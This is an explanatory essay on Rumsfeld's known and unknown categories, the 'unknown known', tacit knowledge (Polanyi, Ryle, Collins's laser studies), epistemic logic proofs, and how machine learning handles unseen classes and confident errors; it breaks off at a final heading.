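# Known unknowns, unknown knowns, and whether systems trained only on text can hold tacit knowledge

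## What did Rumsfeld say, and what is the fourth category he left out?

At a press briefing on February 12, 2002, US Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld sorted knowledge into three kinds. A known known is something a person knows that they know. A known unknown is something they know that they do not know. An unknown unknown is something they do not know, without being aware that they do not know it. The scheme allows a fourth kind that Rumsfeld did not mention, the unknown known, which is something a person knows without being aware that they know it. Writers often equate it with tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but do not, or cannot, put into words.

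The fourth kind, unknown knowns, has lately raised a question about language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. These models learn mostly from what people have written, and people can hardly set out to write down what they do not know they know. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether the models can acquire that knowledge anyway.

### The briefing and its precursors

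Most of the briefing was about Afghanistan. In the transcript, CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), reporters repeatedly ask about a missile strike that may have killed three civilians collecting scrap metal. Near the end, a reporter asked whether any evidence indicated that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and said there were reports of no evidence for a direct link. Reason's *Errol Morris on Donald Rumsfeld, The Unknown Known, and Evidence-Based Journalism* identifies him as Jim Miklaszewski. Rumsfeld replied that he always found reports that something hadn't happened interesting, and went through his three categories. He added that history showed the unknown unknowns to be "the difficult ones."

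One reporter then asked, "is this an unknown unknown?" and Rumsfeld declined to say which it was. Another objected that Miklaszewski had asked whether Rumsfeld knew of any evidence, not about anything unknowable. This seems right, because whatever Iraq was doing, a defense secretary can normally say whether he has seen evidence of it. Rumsfeld answered that he could have said that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He then said he was aware of a lot of evidence "involving Iraq on a lot of subjects" and would not assess it in public.

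Rumsfeld's reply had a serious idea behind it. In his 2011 memoir, *Known and Unknown*, he traces it to a commission on ballistic missiles on which he served in the late 1990s. He first heard a variant of the phrase from a fellow member, William Graham, a former head of NASA. Some of the intelligence officials who briefed the commission had no information about a possible activity and concluded that it had not happened and would not happen. Some countries' missiles then turned out to be more advanced than anyone had thought. In other remarks, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, Rumsfeld said that well-funded intelligence services did not learn of significant events until two, four or six years after they happened, and in some cases as many as thirteen.

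Engineers had used these terms for decades. In 1968 William Bunker, an American lieutenant general, divided the technical problems of complex weapons systems into known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and by the following year the aerospace industry had nicknamed the second kind "unk-unks." In 1979 a consulting engineer told a Canadian inquiry into uranium mining that known unknowns are conditions an engineer can reasonably anticipate but cannot quantify from past experience, while unknown unknowns are conditions that neither experience nor theory gives anyone reason to expect. Metal fatigue in the de Havilland Comet, an airliner that suffered a series of crashes in the 1950s, became a stock example of an unknown unknown.

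These engineers worried about what could go wrong with a machine, so none of them needed a fourth category. People who thought about the knower did include it. In 1955 the psychologists Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham drew the Johari window, a square with four panes that sorts facts about a person's behavior and motives by whether the person is aware of them and whether others are. Its "blind" pane holds what others can see in a person but the person cannot. Much earlier, the early medieval grammarian al-Khalil ibn Ahmad al-Farahidi wrote an Arabic epigram about four kinds of men. One of them knows but does not know that he knows, and al-Khalil says this man is asleep and should be woken.

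### Four cells, and a quarrel about the last

The full grid crosses two questions: does the person know the thing, and do they know where they stand on it?

| | The person knows it | The person does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| **And knows where they stand** | *Known known*: your own telephone number | *Known unknown*: the name of a new neighbor you have not yet met |
| **And does not know where they stand** | *Unknown known*: that English puts size before color, so that a bus is "big and red" but a "big red bus," never a "red big bus." Most native speakers follow the rule and have never noticed it | *Unknown unknown*: the maker has recalled your car for faulty brakes, and the letter went to your old address |

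In the author's note to his memoir, Rumsfeld gives gravity as an example of a known known, the exact extent of Iran's nuclear program as a known unknown, and the attacks of September 11 as an unknown unknown. The note does not include the fourth category, unknown knowns. Others have added it, but they disagree about what belongs there.

The best-known proposal came from the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek in *What Donald Rumsfeld Doesn't Know That He Knows About Torture*, his 2004 essay about Abu Ghraib, the prison near Baghdad where American soldiers photographed themselves humiliating Iraqi prisoners. Žižek defines unknown knowns as things "we don't know that we know" and identifies them with the Freudian unconscious. He argues that the photographs exposed beliefs and practices that Americans disavow even though they form the background of their public values, and he compares the scenes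 to initiation rituals on army bases and in high schools. But he also describes these as practices "we pretend not to know about," and people can pretend not to know something only if they know that they know it. Žižek's case therefore belongs in the fourth category only if people have pretended so thoroughly that they have deceived themselves.

The social scientist Steve Rayner focused on institutions. According to *Unknown Knowns* in Issues in Science and Technology, he used the missing category for things "we don't admit that we know," which he called uncomfortable knowledge. His paper *Uncomfortable knowledge* starts from the observation that an organization has to simplify the world in order to act in it, and so has to keep out whatever contradicts the simplified version. He lists denial, dismissal, diversion and displacement as four ways of doing this. It is hard to dismiss a fact without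 having noticed it, so an individual official who does this is again someone who knows that they know it. An organization is a better example of not knowing what one knows. One department may hold a fact that the decision-makers are unaware of, and the organization then, in a fair sense, has the knowledge without knowing that it has it.

Pearl Harbor may be an example of an unknown known. In his memoir, Rumsfeld agrees with the economist Thomas Schelling that the Americans suffered from a "poverty of expectations," which makes the attack an unknown unknown. Errol Morris, who interviewed Rumsfeld for the documentary *The Unknown Known* (2013), asked him whether it had been a failure of imagination or a failure to look at the available intelligence. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought this the most telling question in the film. If the warnings were already in the files, the Americans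 also failed to use information they had.

A third reading treats unknown knowns as unnoticed competence, with no discomfort involved. Amanda Simpson, a former head of research and technology at Airbus Americas, describes in Aerospace America an experienced engineer to whom a design "feels wrong" before any simulation has confirmed it. The engineer has learned a pattern through long practice but has never spelled it out. This reading brings the fourth category closest to tacit knowledge. Simpson also includes cases that went badly, such as the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 because people assumed that all the teams were using the same units. That assumption was not an unknown known, because it was false and nobody can know a falsehood, even unconsciously, though each team's knowledge of its own units may have been one.

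Rumsfeld makes the same slip in Morris's film *The Unknown Known*. IDFA's festival page for the film quotes a four-part version in which unknown knowns are "things that you think you know" but turn out not to have known. For example, minutes before his famous answer in 2002, Rumsfeld spoke of chemical, biological and radiation capabilities and told reporters, "we know that Iraq has those." American forces later found no weapons of mass destruction there. But an official who is wrong about this doesn't know the truth and is unaware that he doesn't, so the truth is an unknown unknown to him. Late in the film, Rumsfeld gives the opposite definition, things that you know without knowing that you know them. When Morris pointed out the discrepancy and showed him his own memo, Rumsfeld suggested that the memo was wrong.

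In a later essay, *Donald Rumsfeld's Fog of Memos*, Morris dismissed "unknown knowns and the like" as the mere appearance of thought. This is understandable as a judgment on Rumsfeld, who defined the term in two incompatible ways. But Rumsfeld's final definition, which is also the literal one, makes the category precise enough to prove things about.

### What people cannot know about their own knowledge

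Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge, has a short notation for the grid. Let p be any statement. Write K p for "the person knows that p," and ¬ for "not." Write I p for "the person knows neither p nor not-p," in other words is ignorant whether p. The four cells are then:

- Known known: K p and K K p
- Known unknown: I p and K I p
- Unknown unknown: I p and ¬K I p
- Unknown known: K p and ¬K K p

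Two rules govern K: whatever a person knows is true, and a person who knows something also knows whatever follows from it logically. The second rule is an idealization, since real people often miss consequences. The first proof needs only an uncontroversial part of it, that someone who knows "A and B" knows A and knows B.

Suppose a person knows that a particular proposition p is one of their own unknown knowns. Then they know that they know p and that they don't know they know it (K p and ¬K K p).

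1. They know the first half, K p. So K K p.
2. They know the second half, ¬K K p. What a person knows is true. So ¬K K p.
3. Steps 1 and 2 contradict each other, so the supposition is false.

Nobody, therefore, can know that a particular item is currently one of their unknown knowns. When a speaker reads the table above and recognizes the rule about size and color, the rule becomes a known known for that speaker. I can still know that I have some unknown knowns, as long as I cannot say which, and I can know that something was one of mine last week.

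Other people can also know now that I know something without knowing that I know it. The contradiction arises only when I am the one who knows this. A linguist can consistently know that a speaker knows a rule, even if the speaker has never noticed it and does not know that she knows it. But since only truths can be known, a linguist who knows that the speaker knows that p must also know p. An observer who cannot settle p can at most establish the weaker claim that the speaker knows *whether* p.

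If we replace K p with I p in the three steps, they show that nobody can know that a particular item is their unknown unknown, in the sense just defined. The philosopher Kit Fine (2017), in *Ignorance of ignorance*, proved a stronger result. If knowing implies knowing that one knows (K p implies K K p), then nobody can know that they are ignorant of *whether* they are ignorant (I I p) either. This state seems milder because I I p does not explicitly state that the person lacks the answer, only that they cannot tell whether they do.

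A person may not know whether they are ignorant of whether p is true. If they knew p, or knew not-p, then by the assumption they would know that they knew it, and so would know that they were not ignorant. But they do not know this, so they must be ignorant of whether p is true, without knowing that they are. The milder state is therefore an unknown unknown too. A person who knew they were in it would know of their own unknown unknown, which is impossible.

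Fine's theorem implies that someone who is ignorant of their own ignorance cannot discover it by listing everything they know and checking which propositions are missing. *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance* (Fan, 2025), which develops these results technically, explains that this is surprising because the method seems as if it should work in principle.

However, if knowing always implies knowing that one knows, then nobody ever has K p together with ¬K K p, so the fourth cell is empty. Anyone who believes in unknown knowns has to reject this assumption, at least for a single sense of "know," and then Fine's theorem no longer follows. The proof about unknown knowns is unaffected because it doesn't use the assumption.

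Ordinary experience gives some reason to reject this assumption. A quiz contestant says, "I'm not sure whether I know this one," and then gives the right answer. Taken at face value, the contestant knew the answer, did not know that they knew it, and was aware of being unable to tell. If the assumption were true, this could not happen. A defender may reply that the contestant did not strictly know the answer until it came to mind, and it is not obvious how to settle the disagreement.

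We can also keep the fourth cell without giving up so much, by letting the two layers of "know" differ in meaning. Fan does this for other, technical reasons, making one layer at least as demanding as the other. A person might know the rule about size and color in the sense that their speech reliably follows it, but not know that they know it in the more demanding sense of being able to report it. An assumption about only the first sense of "know" then doesn't rule out the fourth cell. This also suggests looking for unknown knowns where what people do shows knowledge they can't report.

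### What "trained only on language" means

Researchers can look for that gap in a language model too. The model splits text into words and pieces of words, turns each piece into a list of numbers, passes these through many layers of arithmetic, and computes a probability for every possible next piece. During training, it does this for a vast body of text, and the training process slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to make the piece that actually came next more probable. Nobody enters facts or rules by hand. The numbers the model computes between its input and its output are its *activations*. Researchers can record these and examine them as well as the model's answers.

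People who describe a model as "trained only on language" may mean any of three things. The narrowest meaning is a model trained only to predict text. More often they mean a model that developers have trained further, using people's ratings of its answers and practice on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems and computer code. This second kind still handles only text, but it has learned from more than what people wrote, such as a rater's preference or the fact that a piece of code failed to run. The first two are text-only models, with no images, sound, sensors or body.

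The phrase "trained only on text" is out of date when people use it to describe a multimodal model, one whose training also included images, sound or video. The leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are multimodal, so what they can do isn't direct evidence of what text alone can teach.

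## What is tacit knowledge, and is it the same as an unknown known?

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell." His first example is that we can recognize a familiar face among a million others, but usually cannot say how. If you describe a friend to someone who has to find them in a crowded station, your description will leave out most of what you would use to recognize them yourself.

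Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, makes the same point about skills. He can say he knows how to ride a bicycle, but this does not mean he can tell how he keeps his balance. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he adds that a rider may have an entirely wrong idea of how he balances and still ride without difficulty.

### From the clues to the whole

Polanyi explained this by distinguishing focal awareness from subsidiary awareness. When I recognize a friend, my attention is on the face, so my awareness of it is focal. My awareness of the eyes, mouth and jawline is subsidiary, because they serve only as clues to whose face it is. I attend from the clues to the whole. Polanyi drew support from Gestalt psychology, which studied how people perceive wholes and had found that parts look different inside a whole than they do alone.

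People can name what they attend to, but they have trouble naming what they merely rely on, because focusing on it breaks up the whole it contributes to. Polanyi writes that "when we focus our attention wholly on a particular, we destroy its meaning."

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Collins (2010) invites skilled touch typists to write out the three rows of letters on a keyboard without looking. He himself had no idea where the letters were, although he was typing that passage fairly accurately.

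However, this account explains less than Polanyi's slogan suggests. If the only problem is that we can't attend to a clue and the whole at once, we can attend to the clue afterwards. A typist can type a sentence slowly, watch where each finger goes, and draw the keyboard. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of Collins's book, asks whether "cannot tell" means that we cannot tell at the time or that we never can. Polanyi's account of attention supports only the claim that we cannot tell at the time. He also writes that we are "uncertain, or entirely ignorant" of the things we rely on, but these are different conditions, because someone who is uncertain which clues they use still knows that they are using some.

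### Knowing how and knowing that

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had approached the matter from another side. Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, separated knowledge of facts from the knowledge that people show when they argue, joke or tie knots well. He was attacking the view that to do something intelligently is to do two things: first consider a truth about how to do it, and then act on that truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes the 1949 version of his main argument, which goes roughly like this:

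1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the person has first considered a proposition about how to do it, and has considered it intelligently.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something that people do well or badly. A chess player can recall a sound maxim and apply it in the wrong position.
3. So before considering that proposition intelligently, the person must have considered another one, about how to consider the first, and so on without end.
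4. Nobody could then ever begin. But people do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

In *Acting Automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) restates the regress using the example of an instruction manual. To follow the manual, you need to know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If that skill also consisted in following instructions, you would need to know how to follow those too, so at some point there has to be a skill that you exercise without following instructions.

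The argument is good, but people sometimes read too much into it. It shows that no set of instructions can supply all the skill needed to follow it, which doesn't mean that any particular skill is beyond description. Someone could write a good manual on using screwdrivers, for example.

Half a century later, Stanley and Williamson gave the best-known reply in *Knowing How* (2001), arguing that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Part of their case is grammatical. "She knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same form as "she knows where to find a doctor," and someone who knows where to find a doctor knows a fact, that there is one at a certain place. Likewise, they say, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows of some way of riding that it is a way for her to ride.

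They also reject the supposition that starts the regress, which is that I must consider a proposition before I can act on my knowledge of it. Borrowing an example from the philosopher Carl Ginet, they point out that whenever I leave the room, I act on my knowledge that turning the knob will open the door, and I don't stop to consider that proposition first. If I can use a fact without considering it, skill can consist in knowing facts without causing a regress.

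A beginner who watches a cyclist may know that the cyclist's way of riding is a way for her to ride too, and still fall off at her first attempt. Stanley and Williamson answer this objection by saying that, to know how to ride, she must also grasp that fact in a practical way, under what they call a practical mode of presentation. This phrase may just be another name for Ryle's knowing how. Navarro (2021) reports in *Knowing how to* that their proposal has been highly contested, and that philosophers on both sides have since offered alternatives.

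Ryle's side also has a weak point. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Know How* suggests that many who accepted his distinction may have confused knowing how to do something with being able to do it. A ski instructor can know how to do a stunt she can't do herself, and may teach it to her pupils.

Whether Stanley and Williamson are right matters less than one might expect to the question of what people can put into words, because someone can know a fact without having a useful sentence for it. Even if the cyclist does know a fact, as they claim, she grasps it in a way that she may be unable to express except by getting on the bicycle and saying "like this."

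### The laser nobody could build from the literature

If a skill involves more than instructions can convey, we might expect people who have only the instructions to fail. Collins (1974) found that this had happened to a group of physicists. *The TEA Set* follows the spread of a new carbon dioxide laser that worked at about atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got one to work much above half that pressure. A Canadian defense laboratory announced the laser early in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He later conducted interviews at five laboratories in North America.

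The laser was a good choice of subject because success was hard to dispute. He recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had one, or had exchanged staff with it. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device.

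The written sources failed to get across one detail, the length of a wire. The line between a large capacitor and the top electrode on a circuit diagram doesn't show how long the wire should be. Builders who worked from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the electrode too long for the laser to work. Collins describes a physicist, Bob Harrison, who knew that these leads had to be "short" and made them short by his own standards, but the laser still failed. He eventually mounted the capacitors upside down in a steel frame above the bench, so that their terminals almost touched the electrode. Physicists later worked out that the length mattered because of the leads' inductance, and put the limit at eight inches.

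Collins's evidence does not show that such skills cannot pass through writing, though he came close to claiming this in 1974, when he denied that scientists pass on their skills "through the medium of the written word." One reason is that some scientists withheld information deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article always contains enough to show that you have done it, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it." Another scientist said that he had always told the truth, but not the whole truth. When authors hold things back on purpose, their readers' failures are weak evidence about what writing could have conveyed.

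The inventors also did not understand their own device. One physicist had four conflicting theories of how it worked. Written information was sometimes worse than none. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which another laboratory found impossible. Two others built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly from templates and the other, an American laboratory, with lengths of aluminum banister rail.

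Collins acknowledged other limits. He had picked a new, experimental field because it was unusually well suited to showing tacit knowledge, and he accepted that a laboratory might one day succeed by working from published sources. By the time he wrote, a much fuller article had appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American group had set out to follow it, but they began by telephoning its authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct.

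The study shows that the writing available at the time was not enough to build the laser, and that neither its writers nor its readers could tell what was missing. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, Collins says that much of the laser builders' knowledge was tacit for no deep reason. A rule like "Keep the lead under eight inches" can be put into words, and somebody could have told them if anyone had known to say it.

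### Three obstacles to saying it

By then Collins had divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stops people from making it explicit.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is tacit because of how people happen to relate to one another. A laboratory may be keeping a secret. An expert may not realize what a beginner lacks. An old warehouseman can fetch any part you describe but could not list the stock from memory, and his employer finds it cheaper to keep him than to pay for a catalog. More candor, time, money or research would make any one piece of this knowledge explicit, but never all of it at once, because there will always be secrets and things scientists are only about to find out.

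Collins's (2000) study of sapphire crystals, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, shows how relational knowledge can stay tacit even when it is, in a sense, already in print. Physicists in Moscow had claimed for about twenty years that vibrations in sapphire died away extremely slowly. The usual measure is the quality factor, or Q, which is higher when the decay is slower. They reported a Q of up to 400 million, while nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million. A Glasgow team passed 100 million in June 1999, after a Moscow physicist had worked alongside them. One of his habits was to hang the crystal from a very short thread. A published diagram had shown a short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a rough sketch rather than advice.

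*Somatic* tacit knowledge is tacit because of what human bodies and brains are like. Here the bicycle returns, with a twist. A few pages after saying that riders cannot tell how they balance, Polanyi himself gives the rule. When the bicycle tips to one side by an angle α, the rider should steer toward that side along a curve of radius r, where v is the speed and

r ∼ v²/α.

The rule follows from simple mechanics. For small angles, gravity tips the bicycle further in proportion to α, and turning pushes it back upright in proportion to v²/r. These effects cancel when v²/r is proportional to α, and rearranging gives the formula. At five meters per second and a tilt of five degrees, the curve should have a radius of about 29 meters. Doubling the tilt should halve that radius, while doubling the speed should quadruple it.

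Beginners don't learn to ride this way, because they would fall before they finished the division. But Collins argues that the only obstacle is that we are too slow. On a small asteroid with hardly any gravity, we would topple slowly enough to look up the right steering angle in a booklet. A machine with quick enough feedback can use such rules on Earth. He therefore thinks that science could in principle make all somatic knowledge explicit, at least as an account of causes, and that engineers could build much of it into machines.

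*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this changes the subject. Whether a robot can balance by formula is a fact about the task of balancing, and it would be odd if a robot in a laboratory could make my knowledge of cycling less tacit. This seems right to me about the rider, whose knowledge hasn't changed. The robot shows that a full statement of how to do something can exist and still be no use to a person who wants to learn it.

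*Collective* tacit knowledge, in Collins's view, belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by living there. Riding a bicycle in traffic takes different knowledge in Amsterdam and Delhi, although balancing is much the same in both. A rider has to know how to catch a driver's eye at a junction and how the driver will interpret it. Following the rule that you should not walk too close to strangers in the street also takes this kind of knowledge, because what counts as too close depends on the country, the hour, the crowd and who the stranger is. Further rules for each of these would themselves need interpreting, which is Ryle's regress again, in a form that philosophers usually credit to Wittgenstein.

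To argue that we can't simply write down every case, Collins imagines a table that pairs every sensible question of up to a hundred characters with an answer of the same length. A keyboard offers about a hundred characters, so the table's makers would have to choose from 10⁴⁰⁰ combinations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Even if they managed it, the table would capture the language at only one moment. If it had been made in the 1940s, its answers would be noticeably out of date today. Collins concluded in 2010 that nobody could make collective knowledge explicit in the foreseeable future, or build a machine that picked it up as people do, though he allowed that some genius might explain it tomorrow.

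Some of his evidence is out of date. As an example of human skill, he noted that we can easily read a paragraph in which the middle letters of every word are scrambled, and he wrote that no machine could make such repairs with a human sensitivity to context. Chatbots now routinely unscramble such paragraphs. He also makes a concession that is important for systems that have only language. He holds that collective knowledge lies largely in how a community talks, so a person can acquire it through conversation without sharing the community's physical practices. He calls this ability interactional expertise.

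### Being unaware and being unable to say

Tacit knowledge is defined by whether people put it into words, and an unknown known by whether they are aware of knowing it. None of Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge is defined by awareness. Knowledge can be tacit without being an unknown known, and vice versa.

A cyclist knows that she knows how to ride, but she cannot say how she stays upright. Her skill is therefore both tacit and a known known. A physicist who keeps a trick from his rivals is an even clearer case, since he knows exactly what he is not telling them.

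The English speaker who says "big red bus" is unaware of the rule she follows for ordering adjectives, but a linguist can state it in half a line. Once she hears the rule, she can check it against what sounds right to her and state it herself. Telling the cyclist that r ∼ v²/α, by contrast, doesn't change how she rides.

Some unknown knowns are hardly tacit at all. For example, a quiz contestant may be unsure whether he knows the answer, and then put it into words without trouble.

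The cyclist follows the balancing rule without having noticed it, as the speaker follows hers, but the rule is an unknown known only if she knows it. Her steering fits the rule, but that isn't enough to show she knows it, since a falling stone's motion also fits the law of gravity. The speaker has a better claim to know her rule, because she hears "red big bus" as a mistake and can correct it. But the difference isn't clear-cut, because a cyclist can also feel that she has turned too sharply. Philosophers have tried to draw the distinction more exactly, including Martin Davies, who looks for a single inner cause behind all the behavior that fits the rule. Whether or not the balancing rule is an unknown known, the cyclist's ability to ride is not, because she knows she has it.

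The same question arises about the laser. Collins uses "unrecognized knowledge" for procedures that work although neither teacher nor learner has noticed that they matter. He remarks in a footnote that "unknown knowledge" is an oxymoron, but not a troublesome one. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* disagrees, because builders who copied short leads from a working laser had no sensitivity to their length, so it is hard to see in what sense anyone *knew* that the leads had to be short. I think the critique is right about this fact. Those builders knew how to make a working laser, and they knew that they knew it. But the importance of lead length was an unknown unknown to them, and they were lucky that the leads they copied were short.

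So tacit knowledge overlaps with the fourth category, unknown knowns, but some unknown knowns are not tacit. The rule about size and color is both tacit and an unknown known, because speakers are unaware of it and so have never put it into words.

The distinction affects what gets into writing. A person cannot state a rule she has not noticed, but if the rule governs how she writes, her writing will contain evidence of it, as "big red bus" does for the rule about adjective order. By contrast, the formula for balancing on a bicycle is in print, but whether a writer can balance on one does not affect her sentences.

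We can sort unsaid knowledge by why it goes unsaid, leaving aside secrets, which their owners could write down if they chose. This splits Collins's category of relational tacit knowledge, because knowledge too obvious to mention leaves different traces from knowledge nobody has noticed. In Collins's algebra example of obvious knowledge, a pupil has to know that x means the same in chalk as in print, but no teacher sets aside a lesson for it.

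| Why it goes unsaid | Example | Is the person aware of knowing it? | What trace it could leave in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsaid because obvious** | An x in chalk and an x in print are the same symbol | Yes, as soon as anyone asks | Few direct statements, mostly in writing for children and outsiders; many passages that make sense only if it is true |
| **Unsaid because unnoticed** | Size comes before color in "big red bus" | No | A regular pattern in what people write, if the knowledge governs their writing; little or nothing if it governs only what they do with their hands |
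| **Statable but useless as instruction** | How to steer so that a bicycle stays upright | Aware of the ability, usually not of the rule | The rule itself, along with coaching tips and descriptions of rides and falls, but not the practiced reactions |
| **Dependent on living in a community** | How close is too close when passing a stranger | Often aware of having a sense of it, but not of everything it depends on | Many judgments about particular cases, in complaints, apologies, jokes and stories, which go out of date as the community changes |

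## How is the four-way scheme used in machine learning?

A program that sorts things into categories will eventually be given something that belongs in none of them, and machine learning researchers use Rumsfeld's terms for this practical problem. The simplest such program is a classifier, which assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. It scores every class on the list and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) points out that traditional classifiers therefore have to put every input into one of the classes they learned in training.

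Suppose the classifier's list of classes contains only "cat" and "dog," and it is given an image of a toaster. The two classes share all the probability, so the classifier will label the toaster a cat or a dog. It may do so confidently if the toaster has a color that the classifier associates with cats.

### Classes a model has never seen

Open-set recognition is the attempt to build classifiers that sort familiar inputs correctly and reject unfamiliar ones. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, cite Rumsfeld and divide classes into four kinds, according to what the developers supply during training:

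- **Known known:** labeled examples of the class.
- **Known unknown:** examples labeled only as not belonging to any class of interest, such as background scenery.
- **Unknown known:** no examples, but a description of the class in words or attributes.
- **Unknown unknown:** neither examples nor a description.

One example uses handwriting. The digits 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9 are known knowns. The letters Z, I, J, Q and U are known unknowns, which the model sees only as things that are not those digits. The other five digits are unknown unknowns, which first appear in the test. If the developers had described an 8 to the model as two stacked loops without ever showing it one, the 8 would have been an unknown known.

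Recognizing a class from its description alone is called zero-shot learning. A model that has learned from other animals what stripes and horses look like may be able to recognize a zebra from only the description "looks like a striped horse". This is very different from knowing something without knowing that you know it, because the developers supplied the description on purpose, and "unknown" means only that the model has never seen an example.

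Geng and colleagues also measure how open a task is, by comparing the number of classes in training with the number in the test:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (training classes + test classes))

If a model is trained on five digits and tested on all ten, the openness is 1 − √(10/15), or about 0.18. Openness is 0 if the test adds no new classes. Researchers can calculate it in a laboratory because they chose the test classes, but nobody can count the new classes that a model could be given outside the laboratory.

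Even within machine learning, writers use the labels differently. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, puts basic open-set recognition under "known unknowns", whereas Geng and colleagues use "unknown unknowns" for the classes that a model should reject. Both choices make sense, because a classifier with a "reject" option allows for unfamiliar classes in general but has no information about any particular one.

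Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) found in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that models trained on enormous numbers of captioned images still have the problem. The models they studied compare an image with a list of labels that the user supplies and pick the closest match, so their answers are still limited to a list. The researchers ran six of these classifiers on 50,000 photographs, once with the correct label on the list and once without it, and tried to use the models' confidence to tell the two cases apart. When they set the confidence threshold low enough to keep 95 percent of the correct answers, only 46 to 58 percent of the accepted answers were correct. When they set it high enough to make 95 percent of the accepted answers correct, they lost at least 88 percent of the correct ones.

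This was a harsh test, since half of the trials had no right answer. Lengthening the list, the obvious remedy, made matters worse because the extra labels led to more mistakes on objects already on it.

### Confident errors

Other researchers define the terms by a model's confidence rather than its training data. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) defines a known unknown as an error the model makes with low confidence, and an unknown unknown as one it makes with high confidence. In the paper's example, a classifier is trained only on black dogs and on white and brown cats. Because color separates the two classes perfectly in training, the classifier may learn to use only color. It will then confidently label a white dog a cat.

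Low-confidence errors are easy to look for, because the model's own scores show where to look. High-confidence errors are not, and checking every confident answer by hand would cost too much. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a search that works within a fixed budget:

1. Collect the inputs that the model confidently assigned to a class where mistakes are costly.
2. Group together inputs that have similar features and received similar confidence scores.
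3. Ask a person for the true label of one input from each group.
4. Spend the rest of the budget mainly on groups that have already produced errors, while still sampling groups that the search has hardly examined.

This works only if the errors cluster, as the white dogs do, and if the recorded features distinguish the clusters. Otherwise it does no better than picking inputs at random.

People can also use their knowledge of the world to search for a model's unknown unknowns. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) describes a game by Attenberg and colleagues in which people look for a model's confident errors. It also describes a method by Vandenhof that approximates the model's behavior with readable rules, then asks crowdworkers to find counterexamples. Given the rule "white animals are cats," most people would soon think of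 a white dog. All of these methods depend on someone other than the model to identify unknown unknowns that the model cannot identify itself.

### What a fixed list leaves out

Developers often add "something else" to the list of hypotheses, which helps with inputs that resemble the negative examples they supplied. But a reasoner who updates probabilities on evidence needs to know how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis. The reasoner can say what kind of photograph to expect if "it is a dog" is true, but not if "it is something I have never thought of" is true, and so has no principled way to raise or lower the second hypothesis's probability. Without such an entry, the listed hypotheses take up all the probability.

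Economists have studied a related problem called unawareness. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, distinguishes lacking information from lacking a conception. Someone who wonders whether it will rain lacks information. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a man who has a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway where he wants it. He doesn't know about the ban, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know about it, because the possibility has never crossed his mind.

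They proved that the standard model of knowledge in economics has no room for this man. The model starts with a list of all the possible states of the world. An event, such as the ban, is the set of states in which it happens, and a person knows that it has happened if it happens in every state they consider possible. The proof, in Schipper's short version, uses four assumptions:

- **Plausibility:** someone who is unaware of an event does not know that it has happened, and does not know that they do not know.
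- **Introspection:** nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a particular event.
- **Reflection:** someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- **Necessitation:** everyone knows whatever is true in every state on the list.

Suppose the man is unaware of the ban.

1. By reflection, he is unaware of his own unawareness of the ban.
2. By plausibility, he therefore does not know that he does not know that he is unaware of the ban.
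3. By introspection, "he does not know that he is unaware of the ban" is true in every state.
4. By necessitation, he knows this. That contradicts step 2, so he cannot be unaware of the ban after all.

The argument applies to anything, not only driveways, so nobody in such a model is ever unaware of anything. The problem comes from necessitation, which assumes that the man understands the whole list of states, including those he has never thought of. Some philosophers dispute how much the theorem rules out, since "aware" has several meanings and the standard model may be adequate for some of them.

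Later models avoid the contradiction by giving each person their own list. In an example Schipper uses, a firm's shares are worth $100. The owner knows that a lawsuit might take $20 off the price but has never thought of an innovation that might add $20, so the owner's list includes only the lawsuit. A potential buyer's list includes only the innovation, and the economist's includes both. The economist can describe what the owner and buyer are each missing. They can each see what the other is missing, but cannot describe what they are missing themselves. A classifier's developers are in the economist's position when they can name things that are not on its list.

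### One term, several meanings

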